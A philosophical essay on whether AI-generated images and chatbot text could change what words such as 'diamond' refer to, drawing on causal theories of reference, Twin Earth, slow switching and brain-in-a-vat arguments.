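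Things are different for a creature that can detect the same thing in several ways. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either one triggers the same inner state, so the state is about what they have in common, the snake, rather than the sight or the sound in particular. One could still say that the state is about "the sight or the sound", but Dretske replied that an animal that can learn has no fixed list of signs. The rat may come to recognise snakes by smell as well. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, and then the list is complete. This objection seems weaker for a public word such as "star" than for one animal's inner states, because new speakers keep learning the word and can always build another instrument for detecting stars.

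Karen Neander answered the distance problem with the rule that when one candidate carries information about another, and not the reverse, the perception is about the other. A worm-shaped pattern on a toad's retina carries information about the worm, but not the reverse, so the toad's perception is about the worm. Peter Schulte objected that this rule could pick out something too distant. He imagined an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that hunt red insects because they need potassium. Neander's rule would allow the toads' perception to be about potassium, although she wanted perception to be about the surfaces of things.

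In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) tries to explain why perception represents external objects rather than light waves or retinal images. He appeals to perceptual constancy, which lets a person see a tennis ball as the same size while its image on the retina grows and shrinks. Many retinal images lead to the same perception, and the simplest thing they have in common is the size of the ball. If there are still several candidates for what the perception represents, Schulte chooses the most immediate. Garson objects that the main idea is a narrower version of Dretske's, and that the preference for simple candidates is an ad hoc addition.

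Schulte's theory covers only sensory perception, and it may well imply that a person looking at a monitor perceives the monitor. The word "diamond" could still refer to something further away. Dretske's idea is more helpful for words. People have studied stars with the naked eye, telescopes and spectrographs, and jewellers look at diamonds, scratch things with them and test how well they conduct heat. The stars and the diamonds are what these methods have in common. On his idea, though, if AI output became people's only route to diamonds, they would be in much the same position as the bacteria. Using ten chatbots would not help if all ten had learned from the same pictures.

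Kendall Walton went further in *Transparent Pictures* (1984), claiming that people literally see things through photographs, as they do through mirrors and telescopes. On his view, someone can see a great-grandmother who died before he was born. A photograph depends on the scene in front of the camera whatever the photographer believes, whereas a painting depends on what the painter believes. An explorer who hallucinated a dinosaur might sketch one, but his photographs would show only jungle. Gregory Currie objected that seeing a thing normally tells people where it is in relation to them, and a photograph does not. This is a good reason to doubt that looking at a photograph is seeing the thing in it. The objection matters less for reference, because the photograph depends on the thing either way, and Devitt could perhaps let the photograph ground a word in that thing.

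Walton did not extend his claim to words. If a machine printed descriptions of the scene in front of it, the descriptions would also depend on the scene, but nobody would see the scene by reading them. He noted that a house is easy to confuse with a barn, both in life and in a photograph, while the printed word "house" is easier to confuse with "hearse". An AI system's live picture of a vault and its written description may therefore depend equally on the vault and still give people different kinds of contact with it.

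### Would the output have differed?

Dretske and Walton both rely on the idea that what reaches the perceiver depends on the thing itself. One can test for this dependence by asking whether the output would have differed if the thing had been different. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use a similar test as a rough guide to whether a model's text has the right causal connection to the text it learned from. Applied to the things an AI output presents, the test separates relayed outputs from generated ones. An output is relayed if it would have differed had the particular thing it presents been different, and generated if it does not depend on the present state of any particular thing it appears to show.

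A live camera feed from the SmartVault mostly passes the test. If a thief took the stone, the screen would show an empty pedestal, but if the thief left a perfect glass copy, the picture would stay the same. The feed is relayed with respect to the presence and shape of something on the pedestal, but not its material. If the system replaced the footage with a recording, the picture would no longer depend on the pedestal at all. The test therefore has to specify a particular difference, since the result for a stone's position can differ from the result for its chemistry.

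An enhanced photograph can depend on its subject in some places and not in others. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a diamond with a chipped edge. An AI model sharpens it and fills in the edge, because it has learned from thousands of pictures of intact stones. The colour and outline in the new image still depend on the stone, but the edge would have looked the same with or without the chip. Nothing in the image shows a viewer where the photograph ends and the model's guess begins.

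When a chatbot summarises a newspaper article reporting that thieves took a diamond from a museum, there are two dependences to check. The summary depends on the article, and the article depends on the theft if the journalist did her job. If the thieves had taken a ruby, she would have written "ruby" and so would the chatbot. If she made the story up, the summary still relays the article faithfully, but it doesn't trace back to any theft. If the chatbot adds a wrong date of its own, that date depends on neither the article nor the theft.

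A model can relay a fact without drawing on a new article. It can give the weight of the Hope Diamond, about 45.5 carats, because many people wrote it down before the developers trained the model. This answer counts as relayed because it would have been different if the stone had weighed something else. But it would be the same if someone had cut the stone in half this morning, so a relayed answer can be out of date and still be connected to the stone.

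A wholly generated picture fails the test. If someone asks an image model for "a diamond on a pedestal", the picture could have come out differently without any real stone being different, and changing any one stone today would not alter it. The picture still depends on diamonds in general, because the model learned from photographs, some of which showed diamonds. If all diamonds had been opaque and brown, those photographs would have looked different, and so would the model's pictures.

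The robin on a Christmas card depends on robins in the same general way, and "robin" still refers to the birds. So generating a picture of something doesn't by itself give the word for it a new referent. Neander's asymmetry, extended from perception to pictures, would even favour the stones as the referent of "diamond", since a generated picture carries some information about what diamonds are like and the stones carry none about the picture.

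But this general dependence can weaken. Image models may learn from glass imitations, drawings and the output of earlier models as well as from photographs of stones. Lederman and Mahowald set aside a similar complication for text by assuming that people wrote everything their models learn from. If each new image model learned mainly from the last one's pictures, its own pictures would still trace back to real stones, but small changes could build up over the generations. The resemblance to real stones might become faint, and if jewellers developed a new cut, it might never appear in the pictures.

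Generated pictures can also make relayed ones less informative. In Dretske's example, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them, a ring would no longer indicate a visitor, even when one had come. Similarly, a picture of a diamond on a pedestal is good evidence of a diamond only where such pictures rarely appear without one. This matters less for reference than for knowledge. A person who can't tell a relayed picture from a generated one may not know whether a stone is there, but she can still be wondering about a stone.

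### Words that pass through a language model

Most people learn words from other people's speech and writing, and increasingly they may learn them from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting what comes next in enormous quantities of text. A text-only model has never seen a diamond, so it's natural to suspect that the word "diamond" loses its connection to the stones when people learn it from the model.

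Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this suspicion rests on a mistaken picture of reference. They compare two cases in which someone sees the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the second, a logic student called Luke texts it after reading it in a short article, the only thing he has ever seen about Peano. The sentence is false, because the proof was Gödel's. Luke has made a mistake about Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. Luke has never met Peano and has no true, informative beliefs about him, so the history of the word "Peano" in his linguistic community must connect his use of it to the man.

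The text that a model learns from has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen infer that a model's lack of experience does not prevent its words from referring. In their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses the word, and perhaps on whether it can have a very undemanding intention to use words as that community does. They leave both questions open. Their caution is sensible, but they have only removed one argument against reference in language models and have not yet shown that the words refer.

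In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to close the gap without attributing mental states to models. He thinks Kripke required an intention to follow the previous speaker only because it secures continuity between old and new uses of a name. A person needs this intention when she first picks up the name. After that, she only needs to avoid forming an intention to use it differently, since people rarely think about whom they borrowed a name from. Koch argues that training replaces the first intention in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as its training text does, and that a model with no intentions cannot form a conflicting one later.

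Koch extends the argument to words for kinds, such as "gold" and "water", which on Kripke's view pass from speaker to speaker as names do. "Diamond" would be another such word. He also adapts Evans's theory. On this version, if a model's information about a name consists of statistics about the surrounding words, the name refers to the dominant source of the information held by the people who wrote the training text. A model's "diamond" then refers to stones because those writers used the word to refer to stones.

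Koch's argument works well against the complaint that a model lacks intentions, but it can't guarantee that reference stays the same. "Madagascar" shifted from part of the African mainland to the island even though speakers intended to follow earlier usage, and training that imitates earlier usage is unlikely to be more reliable. If a later model learned mostly from the output of earlier ones, Evans's rule, in Koch's version, would tie reference to a body of text that fewer and fewer people had written. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a different worry. It grants that the history of words is important but warns that a historical link from a model's output back to an object is, on its own, too thin an account of reference.

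Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the optimistic view altogether. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs mean nothing. For example, if a speaker says "A bat is stuck in the window" believing that a flying mammal is stuck there, and it is really a piece of cricket equipment, she has said something false. This is so even though everyone around her would naturally take her to mean the equipment, because her intention determines which word she used. They argue that the same holds for all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. They allow the intentions to be implicit, so a child can have them without knowing what a convention is.

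Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their claim that models lack even implicit intentions by pointing to how the systems work. A model breaks text into fragments, many of which aren't words, and turns each into a list of numbers called a vector. "Bat" starts with the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the equipment, but the later stages of a modern model adjust that vector based on the surrounding words, so "bat" near "cave" and "bat" near "cricket" end up with different vectors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector in both senses, which is true only of the starting vector. This weakens their example more than their argument, since they also hold that no set of vectors determines how it should be interpreted.

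They reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that Kripke himself required an intention to defer, so picking up a word from a community isn't enough. This is a fair account of Kripke, but Koch can answer that Kripke was describing people and that something other than that intention could secure continuity of reference. Who is right depends on whether the intention matters in itself or only for what it achieves, and Kripke's remarks about aardvarks don't settle that.

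### Copied words and new names

Lederman and Mahowald take a position between these two. A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopied biography of Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, because its words derive their reference from what the biographer wrote. They argue that a language model's words can refer in the same derivative way, even in sentences nobody has written before. The individual words come from human text, and how the model combines them depends on whether that text was intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

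Hattiangadi and Schoubye object with a counterfactual. Imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would be identical to one trained on English, so they conclude that it cannot be sensitive to meaning. Even so, the model's output could still be meaningful. A photocopier would also treat a page of that language exactly as it treats English, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. A copy can inherit its meaning from the page's history without the machine detecting that meaning. Their stronger objection is that a language model rearranges text, whereas a photocopier preserves it.

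But some words that models produce have no earlier use to inherit a reference from. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who was active in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although very probably no one had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then describes it using those names. They expect that models can do this but had not tested it thoroughly.

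If such names refer, and models have no intentions, some human's intentions should explain why. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback during training, the developers, the person who wrote the prompt and the reader. They doubt the first three because the names would seem to refer just as well if the model had no feedback training, was built for some other purpose, or received the same prompt by chance. The reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader could equally make sense of letters the wind had blown into the sand, so appealing to readers doesn't yet explain why only the model's name refers.

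Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that the simplest explanation of "Marion Starlight" is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. They argue that anyone who thinks this view might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions, but they don't claim to have proved the view. One could also describe the case without attributing intentions to the model, since the surrounding facts already single out Robespierre and a reader could take the new name as shorthand for whoever fits them.

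### A word learned from a chatbot

The disagreement might seem to matter a great deal to people who learn words from chatbots. Suppose a woman has never heard of carbonado, a dark, porous form of diamond. A chatbot wrongly describes it as a blue gemstone, and she asks a jeweller to show her a blue carbonado.

If Koch is right, the chatbot's word already referred to the dark stone, and hers does too, because she borrowed it. Mandelkern and Linzen would agree if the chatbot belongs to the linguistic community. On Lederman and Mahowald's view, the chatbot's word refers derivatively, like a word in a photocopied dictionary, and that is enough for her to learn the word. In each case her position is like Luke's, and her one belief about carbonado is false.

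If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the answer on her screen meant nothing. They explain that people give such text an "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it. The answer would not be testimony, so if she learned something true from it, she would not have learned it by taking someone's word. But her own use of "carbonado" need not be meaningless. In English, the word already refers to a stone that miners and jewellers know. If she intends to use the word as they do, she can borrow its reference from them, even if the chatbot didn't refer to that stone.

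So for a word that many people still use, all these views allow the learner to refer to the ordinary thing. They differ when nobody else uses the word. If the woman had picked up an invented name like "Marion Starlight", then on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view she could not rely on other English speakers to supply its referent. She would have to give it one herself, perhaps by deciding to use the name for whoever fits the description. On Lederman and Mahowald's view, the model might already have given the name its referent. Koch, too, thinks that a model could in principle introduce a name through a description and that users could then adopt it. If models regularly introduced words, some people would use words that came from no earlier human speaker. This would add new words without changing what existing words refer to.

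Even someone with no direct access to the world can borrow reference from other people. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen that displays text. He learns to use it so well that he can ask to get out or repeat a common mistake about the mathematician Peano. They think his words refer to things outside the chamber because he learned them from people whose words do. Izzy's case is encouraging for anyone who learns about diamonds only from a screen. But the people who write to Izzy deal with the things they write about, and someone who learns only from a screen might lose that advantage.

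### What a shifted word could refer to

Even if the connection between "diamond" and the stones did eventually break, it wouldn't follow that the word had come to refer to AI output. A word can lose one referent without gaining another. Kripke's example in *Naming and Necessity* is "Santa Claus". A causal chain may lead from children's use of the name back to Saint Nicholas, a fourth-century bishop, but the children probably aren't talking about him.

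Generated images resemble the Santa Claus case more than the Madagascar case. Children's beliefs about Santa Claus, such as that he has reindeer and lives at the North Pole, come from stories, songs and advertisements. Retellings gradually replaced the information about the bishop, and no other real man became the source of these beliefs. If AI output about diamonds became so inaccurate that people learned that diamonds sing and melt in sunlight, the word "diamond" might gradually stop referring to the stones in the same way. The comparison is weaker as long as AI output describes diamonds as hard crystals of carbon that miners dig up, because most of what people learn from it still fits the stones.

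On one view, "Santa Claus" now refers to a fictional character. Kripke later held that such characters are abstract things that exist because people tell stories. By analogy, "diamond" might come to refer to a fictional kind of stone that belongs to AI-made pictures and stories, as unicorns belong to legend. However, fiction requires a storyteller, and parents know that they are making Santa Claus up. People in the imagined society aren't pretending, since they sincerely believe that the pictures show real stones, and a mistake doesn't become fiction merely because many people share it.

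A sincere mistake can leave a word with no referent. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers called it Vulcan and some reported seeing it, but no such planet existed, so the name referred to nothing. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without an extra planet. If "diamond" had lost its connection to the stones and people still believed they were talking about a real mineral, that word might also refer to nothing.

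Neither outcome would make the viewer right about the vault. If "diamond" referred to nothing, "The diamond is there" would not be true, whatever the screen showed. If it referred to a fictional kind, the sentence could be true only within a fiction, just as "Santa Claus has reindeer" is true in the stories. The human simulator's "yes" would be correct outright only if "diamond" had a new referent that was actually in the place "there" refers to.

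The remaining candidate is an AI-presented appearance. Words can refer to things on screens. "Folder" once referred only to a cardboard sleeve for papers, but many people now use it mostly for something on a computer. Koch draws on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argues that a word can pick out a kind through examples whenever there is a relatively objective type to pick out, natural or not. Diamond appearances may be such a type.

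But unlike most generated pictures, a computer folder stays where the user put it, and she can open it, move it, and be wrong about its contents. People had reasons to talk about the folder on the screen and knew that they were doing so. They also kept using the word for paper folders. A person who looks at a generated picture of a diamond usually has no interest in the picture itself and will not see it again.

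The island of Madagascar was an even better candidate because it was something definite for the name to shift to. It was a single place that had existed long before anyone gave it the name, and sailors could return to it. Mapmakers had drawn it wrongly, but they could correct their maps by checking them against the real coast. Different people could compare what they had found and be confident that they were talking about the same place.

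Generated pictures of diamonds are less definite. One picture shows a round stone with 58 facets and the next a square one with 30, and neither misrepresents the other. There may be no fact about how many facets "the diamond" has beyond what the latest picture shows. It's also unclear whether the word would refer to the individual image, the pattern it shares with similar images, or a look that a stone could also have. If it refers to the look of a diamond, we seem to need the stones to say which look that is, although people who had forgotten the stones could perhaps learn it from examples.

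With so many poor candidates, the most likely result of a broken connection may be that "diamond" has no determinate reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar problem about names in language models. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if a model treats the name as a single item, no one person may be the dominant source of what it has learned. The word "diamond" could likewise have stones, imitations and countless pictures as its sources, with none dominant. "The diamond is there" would then be true on some ways of settling the reference and false on others, and people's use of the word would not decide between them.

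An AI system could supply a better candidate for what "diamond" refers to by keeping track of one diamond that every viewer sees in the same place, with the same flaw on its left side, an owner and a record of past sales. People could be wrong about the flaw and look again to check. They could steal the diamond, at least in the sense of changing the record. If they came to care about it for its own sake, the word "diamond" could refer to an object almost as stable as an island, and they might well go on using the same word for the stones.

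## How long and how complete the replacement would have to be

Even if AI systems gave people a stable on-screen diamond to talk about, someone who had grown up with the stones would not start using "diamond" to refer to the on-screen version the first time she looked at a screen. How soon the word's reference would shift for her, if it ever did, depends on how much of her contact with the stones the screen had replaced, and for how long. Nobody has observed such a shift, so the best available guide is a set of thought experiments about people who lose all contact with the things their words used to refer to.

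These come from a debate about externalism, the view that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) sets out the best-known argument for it, published by Hilary Putnam in the 1970s. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "water", and neither knows any chemistry. Externalists judge that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, although nothing inside the two men explains the difference.

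### A move to a duplicate world

In Tyler Burge's (1988) version of this story, someone carries Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he goes about his usual life there without noticing. When he asks for "water" on the first morning, he is still talking about H₂O, and he is wrong about what is in the glass. But he keeps using the word around XYZ and discussing the stuff with people who have always called it "water", and in time his word refers to XYZ too. Philosophers call this slow switching, the gradual change in a person's concepts after an unnoticed move to an environment with different things in it.

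In Michaelson's version of the story, a hermit called Olop falls asleep on Madagascar and wakes up on Twin Madagascar, an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. Olop lives out a solitary life there and calls the place "Madagascar". According to Michaelson, the standard reaction is that it would take quite some time for Olop's name to refer to the new island instead of the old one. Because Olop never speaks to anyone, only perception and habit could change what the name refers to, so the verdict that it eventually shifts is less secure than it is for Oscar. Someone who thinks that reference depends on conforming to a community's usage could say that Olop's only community is back on Earth, and that the name still refers to the island there.

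The literature gives no more exact duration than "quite some time". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Jane Heal pointed out that if someone asked Oscar in his first few days what he meant by "water", he would give a mixed list, including what he bathed in last week and what is in this glass now. She then asked when such a switch would be complete. On Putnam's account, "water" applies to whatever is the same stuff as certain standard samples, and Heal argued that people can use words this way only because they remember particular samples and can recognise them again. The switch therefore happens when samples from the new place replace the old ones as the standard. How long that takes is still open, since a man might treat the lake he learned to swim in as his standard for water all his life.

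Philosophers also disagree about whether Oscar loses his old concept or only gains a second one. Suppose after some years he says, "Water is the only thing I drink now, but years ago I drank water with gin." The first "water" seems to refer to the XYZ in front of him, and if he means the same stuff both times, so does the second. But if we start from his memory of the gin, which he drank with H₂O, we can conclude that both refer to H₂O. Heal thought either reading might be appropriate, depending on one's purpose. If Oscar has both concepts, each half of the sentence can be true, but he is talking about two liquids while thinking they are the same.

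Sanford Goldberg suggested interpreting Oscar's words by his present surroundings unless there is a reason not to. One such reason is that he has only just arrived. Another is that he is reporting a particular event that happened on Earth, which Goldberg thought was enough if Oscar would also reject the Twin Earth reading on learning of the switch. This is close to Evans's reaction test, and it allows a word to take a new referent when a person talks about today but keep its old one when she talks about her childhood.

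Some switches require only a move to another country. Peter Ludlow noted that "chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings between British and American English. An American who settles in London might order "endive" for years without realising that she was asking for the plant she used to call "chicory".

In all these cases, however, the new thing is of the same sort as the old one. XYZ quenches thirst, Twin Madagascar has beaches, and both endive and chicory go in a salad. A picture of a diamond, by contrast, can't be used to tip a drill. A closer comparison is Dry Earth, which Paul Boghossian imagined as a planet like ours, except that wherever we have water it has holograms that its inhabitants mistake for a real liquid. The intuition is that their word "water" refers to nothing, even though the holograms cause everything they say about water. If that is right, Oscar's word would not come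 to refer to the holograms if he moved to Dry Earth, even though they would be everywhere. It might go on referring to H₂O for the rest of his life, or it might eventually refer to nothing, like his neighbours' word.

### A lifetime in the vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described a more complete replacement. A brain floats in a vat, and a supercomputer feeds it the experiences of an ordinary life. The brain has always been there, and its world contains only brains, the vat and the laboratory with its computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains that in Putnam's version all this came about at random, without a scientist setting it up.

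Putnam argued that a person can know she is not such a brain. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion. With the support for the first premise spelled out, it goes as follows:

1. To refer to a kind of thing such as trees, a speaker needs suitable causal contact with things of that kind. The contact can be indirect, through the people her language came from, or she can define a word using other words that meet the condition.
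2. The brain has had no suitable contact with trees, brains or vats, and it has no linguistic ancestors who did.
3. So its word "tree" does not refer to trees, and its phrase "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in vats.
4. The person thinking through this argument can refer to brains in vats.
5. So she is not a brain of this kind.

The third step rests on Putnam's view that resemblance isn't enough for reference. This can seem surprising, because the brain's experiences of trees are just like anyone else's. Putnam asked readers to suppose that Mars has no trees and that a Martian sees some spilled paint and forms a mental image exactly like a person's image of a tree. The Martian's image isn't of a tree, because trees had nothing to do with it, and they had nothing to do with the brain's experiences either.

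Critics have mostly attacked the fourth step. They say that if a brain in a vat can't refer to brains in vats, then nobody can claim to be able to refer to them without first knowing that she isn't one. Thorpe and Wright answer that a sceptic who raises the possibility has to assume that the listener understands it, but they conclude only that the charge of begging the question is "not proven". We need only the first three steps for reference shift.

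Putnam suggested that the brain's words might refer to its own experiences, to the electrical signals that cause them, or to features of the program. In that case the brain could be right when it thinks "There is a tree", because something in the program would make the thought true. Thorpe and Wright are less sure, because Putnam said very little about which kinds of causal contact give a word its referent. The brain's interactions with the computer may all be of the wrong kind, and its thoughts might then be neither true nor false.

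A society that learned about diamonds from AI output would differ from Putnam's brain in a vat. Its members' ancestors would have dug up and worn diamonds, and Putnam's argument allows contact through other speakers. Its AI systems would also have learned from photographs and writing by people who knew the stones. The brain has no such source. Putnam probably left the scientist out because a programmer who had seen trees might have connected the brain's experiences to them. So the argument does not show that "diamond" would lose its connection to the stones, even if people saw them only on screens. It also doesn't show that the connection would last, because contact is necessary but, as in the Madagascar case, not always enough.

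### Someone envatted last night

Thorpe and Wright also consider a woman who led a normal life until last night, when scientists drugged her, removed her brain and connected it to a computer that continues her experiences so smoothly that she notices nothing. The scientists then accidentally destroyed most of the rest of the world.

Thorpe and Wright say that no plausible form of externalism would stop this woman from referring to brains in vats. She learned her words in a world of ordinary things. When she thinks "There is a tree outside my window", she is thinking about trees, and she is wrong. Her beliefs about where she grew up and what she did last week are still true.

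Her present experiences could be exactly the same as those of a brain that has always been in a vat, yet her words have kept their referents. So having the computer replace all her contact with the world isn't enough for a shift, at least on the first day. The slow-switching cases suggest that it might become enough after many years, if the program contained something suitable for her words to refer to. But the change could take longer than one lifetime if other brains grew up in the vat and learned to talk from her. They would get "tree" from someone who had climbed trees, much as the younger villagers in Evans's story could talk about Turnip without ever having met him.

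Thorpe and Wright point out that the woman's old knowledge also gives her a reason to doubt that anyone has envatted her, because she remembers that last week no surgeon could have done it. People who depend on AI systems are in a better position than she is, because they know that the systems exist and can ask how a picture was made and what it shows.

### Are the things in a virtual world real?

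The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) argues that a lifelong vat-dweller, whose world is a computer simulation, has largely true beliefs about that world. In his view, the claim that we live in such a simulation amounts to three claims about reality: that physical processes consist of computation at a deeper level, that our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it, and that beings outside physical space created it. If these claims were true, tables would still exist but would ultimately be made of bits, much as they are made of particles according to physics. So a person in the simulation who thinks "I have hair" is right.

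Chalmers limits this conclusion to people who have always been inside, so it does not apply to the woman envatted last night. But he later defended a related view about the virtual reality people can already enter with a headset. In *The Virtual and the Real* (Chalmers, 2018), he argues that virtual objects are real digital objects and not fictional ones.

Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real calculator because it really calculates. Juul (2019) replies in *Virtual Reality* that virtual objects copy only some features of the things they are based on, and that always leaving things out is part of what makes games and virtual worlds what they are. A virtual diamond might sparkle and sell for a high price, but it won't scratch even virtual glass unless somebody has programmed it to. The objection is weaker against the simulation in Chalmers's earlier paper, which could keep track of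 every particle. It is very strong against a picture of a diamond on a screen, which copies almost nothing but the diamond's look.

Champagne (2024) objects that many people, himself included, care whether a thing is real or virtual. This objection also bears on reference. Even if Chalmers is right that a digital diamond is a real object, a player who takes off her headset and says she has never owned a diamond is using the word for stones. Chalmers has shown at most that a lasting virtual world contains something "diamond" could refer to. Whether the word does refer to it depends on how people use the word, and people who care about the difference have a reason to keep the two uses separate.

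### Why a speaker might not notice

Oscar feels nothing when his word shifts. One might think that he could find out by examining his own thoughts, since people normally know what they are thinking without having to look at the world. Boghossian (1989) used slow switching to argue that externalism threatens this sort of self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his memory argument in a version adapted from Ludlow:

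1. If Oscar forgets nothing, he still knows later whatever he knew earlier.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, Oscar does not know that he once had a certain thought about H₂O, because he no longer has thoughts about H₂O.
4. So he did not know it at the time, either.

Critics have rejected each premise. Anthony Brueckner argued that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when she enters a county full of fake barns, even if she still believes it and it is still true. He also argued that if Oscar can no longer recall something about water, then he has forgotten something, whatever the state of his brain. Burge held that memory preserves a thought with its original content, so Oscar can still know on Twin Earth what he thought on Earth. Ludlow once held that memory supplies a content that suits a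 person's present surroundings. On this view, Oscar's old belief that he could drown in water becomes a belief that he could drown in XYZ, which is just as useful to him. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both the argument and its critics have ignored scientific findings about memory.

The critics may well have defended self-knowledge successfully, but none of their replies would help Oscar discover the switch. On Ludlow's account, the contents of his memories have changed along with the meaning of his word, so he has no memory of the old meaning to compare with the new one. On Burge's account, the old thought survives, but Oscar can't tell it apart from the new one by reflection alone. Burge also pointed out that some thoughts guarantee their own truth. If Oscar thinks "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", he is right on either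 planet. This supports his knowledge of his own mind, but he can't use it to detect the switch because the thought is true both before and after.

Anyone who tried to complain about the change would have a similar problem. Suppose that "diamond" has come to refer to AI-presented appearances, and a woman suspects that it used to refer to something else. She says, "The word 'diamond' no longer refers to diamonds." Her suspicion is right, but her sentence is false, because the word "diamonds" at the end of it now refers to the appearances too. The sentence "'Diamond' refers to diamonds" is true in her language, as it is in ours. The brain in a vat has the same problem on a larger scale, since, as Thorpe and Wright note, it can't even think of the possibility that it is a brain in a vat.

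But the woman can rephrase her complaint. She can talk about "the hard crystals of carbon that our great-grandparents wore in rings", provided that "carbon", "crystal" and "ring" haven't shifted as well. Philosophers do this whenever they discuss Madagascar. They can't use "Madagascar" in its old sense without explaining themselves, but they can use other words to say that the name once referred to part of the African mainland. She would be unable to state her complaint only if most of her vocabulary had shifted with "diamond", or if nobody had kept a record of what the word once meant, and the greater danger is that she might never think to complain.

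### What keeps a word in place

Oscar, Olop and the brains have no contact with the things that English speakers on Earth call "water", "Madagascar" and "trees", but people who use AI systems still have some. When AI-mediated contact replaces only part of a person's contact with the world, three things can keep her words referring to what they referred to before: direct contact with the old referents, deference to people who know more about them, and the intention to name a kind by its nature rather than its appearance.

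Direct contact matters most for things that people meet every day. Someone who drinks water and walks on grass is unlikely to start using "water" and "grass" for pictures, however many pictures she sees. For rarer things, how often people see an example may matter less than whether they use examples to set the standard. If Heal is right about samples, a few diamonds in a museum could do more to keep "diamond" referring to the stones than their share of all encounters would suggest. Direct contact would stop preserving the word's reference once people no longer used the stones to decide what counts as a diamond. For example, a child might see a small, cloudy stone in the museum and say, "That's not a real diamond. It doesn't look like the ones on the screen." If the adults correct her, they are still using the stones as the standard, but if they agree, and go on agreeing after they learn what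 the stone is, they have begun to use a different one.

A word can keep its reference even after everyone has lost direct contact with what it refers to. No one alive has seen a living dodo, and most people know the bird from pictures, many of which probably make it too fat. "Dodo" still refers to the bird because people intend to talk about a kind of animal that once lived on Mauritius, and they expect anyone who has studied the bones to correct the pictures.

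Their reliance on people who study the bones is an example of what Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. O'Madagain's *Outsourcing Concepts* gives the example of Ned, who thinks that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose. We would say that Ned has a false belief about narcolepsy, not a true belief about some nasal complaint. On Putnam and Burge's view, doctors' understanding of the word fixes what Ned's word refers to.

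Explaining how this works is harder. On one account, Ned uses "narcolepsy" to mean "whatever the experts mean by 'narcolepsy'". O'Madagain objects that Ned might sincerely deny that he was thinking about a word. A young child can believe that the stove runs on gas without having a concept of meaning. And if Ned and his doctor can have the same thought about narcolepsy, the doctor would have to think of it as whatever she herself means by the word, which is absurd. O'Madagain suggests instead treating other people's minds as a place where Ned stores part of his knowledge, as a forgetful man might store directions in a notebook.

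Stored knowledge is useful only if someone can access it. In another of O'Madagain's examples, a man hears from a neighbour that artichokes cure arthritis. He doesn't know which vegetables artichokes are, but he can find out by asking the grocer, who can point to them.

Suppose that the grocer relies on AI too. He can't recognise an artichoke, so he holds his phone over the crates and reads out the name it gives. The phone's answer is a relayed output, so the customer's word is still connected to artichokes, just as a gemmologist's word is connected to diamonds when she tests a stone with an instrument. As long as the phone is usually right, the grocer's word refers to artichokes no less than it would if he relied on his eyes.

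The connection is weaker if a gemmologist stops testing stones and asks a chatbot what diamonds are like. Its answers still derive from earlier gemmologists' examinations of stones, but nobody is checking those answers against stones any more. If she publishes them and developers train the next chatbot on them, the public defers to her, she defers to the chatbot, and the chatbot's output depends on her own profession's writing. There would then be no obvious way to correct errors. Even if experts used AI heavily, deference would stop fixing the word's reference only if they also stopped using any method that responds to the stones themselves, and people stopped treating the older experts as the authority when older and current experts disagreed.

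Most subjects have few experts. This is a weakness as well as a strength, because a change in how a few thousand gemmologists work could matter more to the reference of "diamond" than what a billion other people see on their screens.

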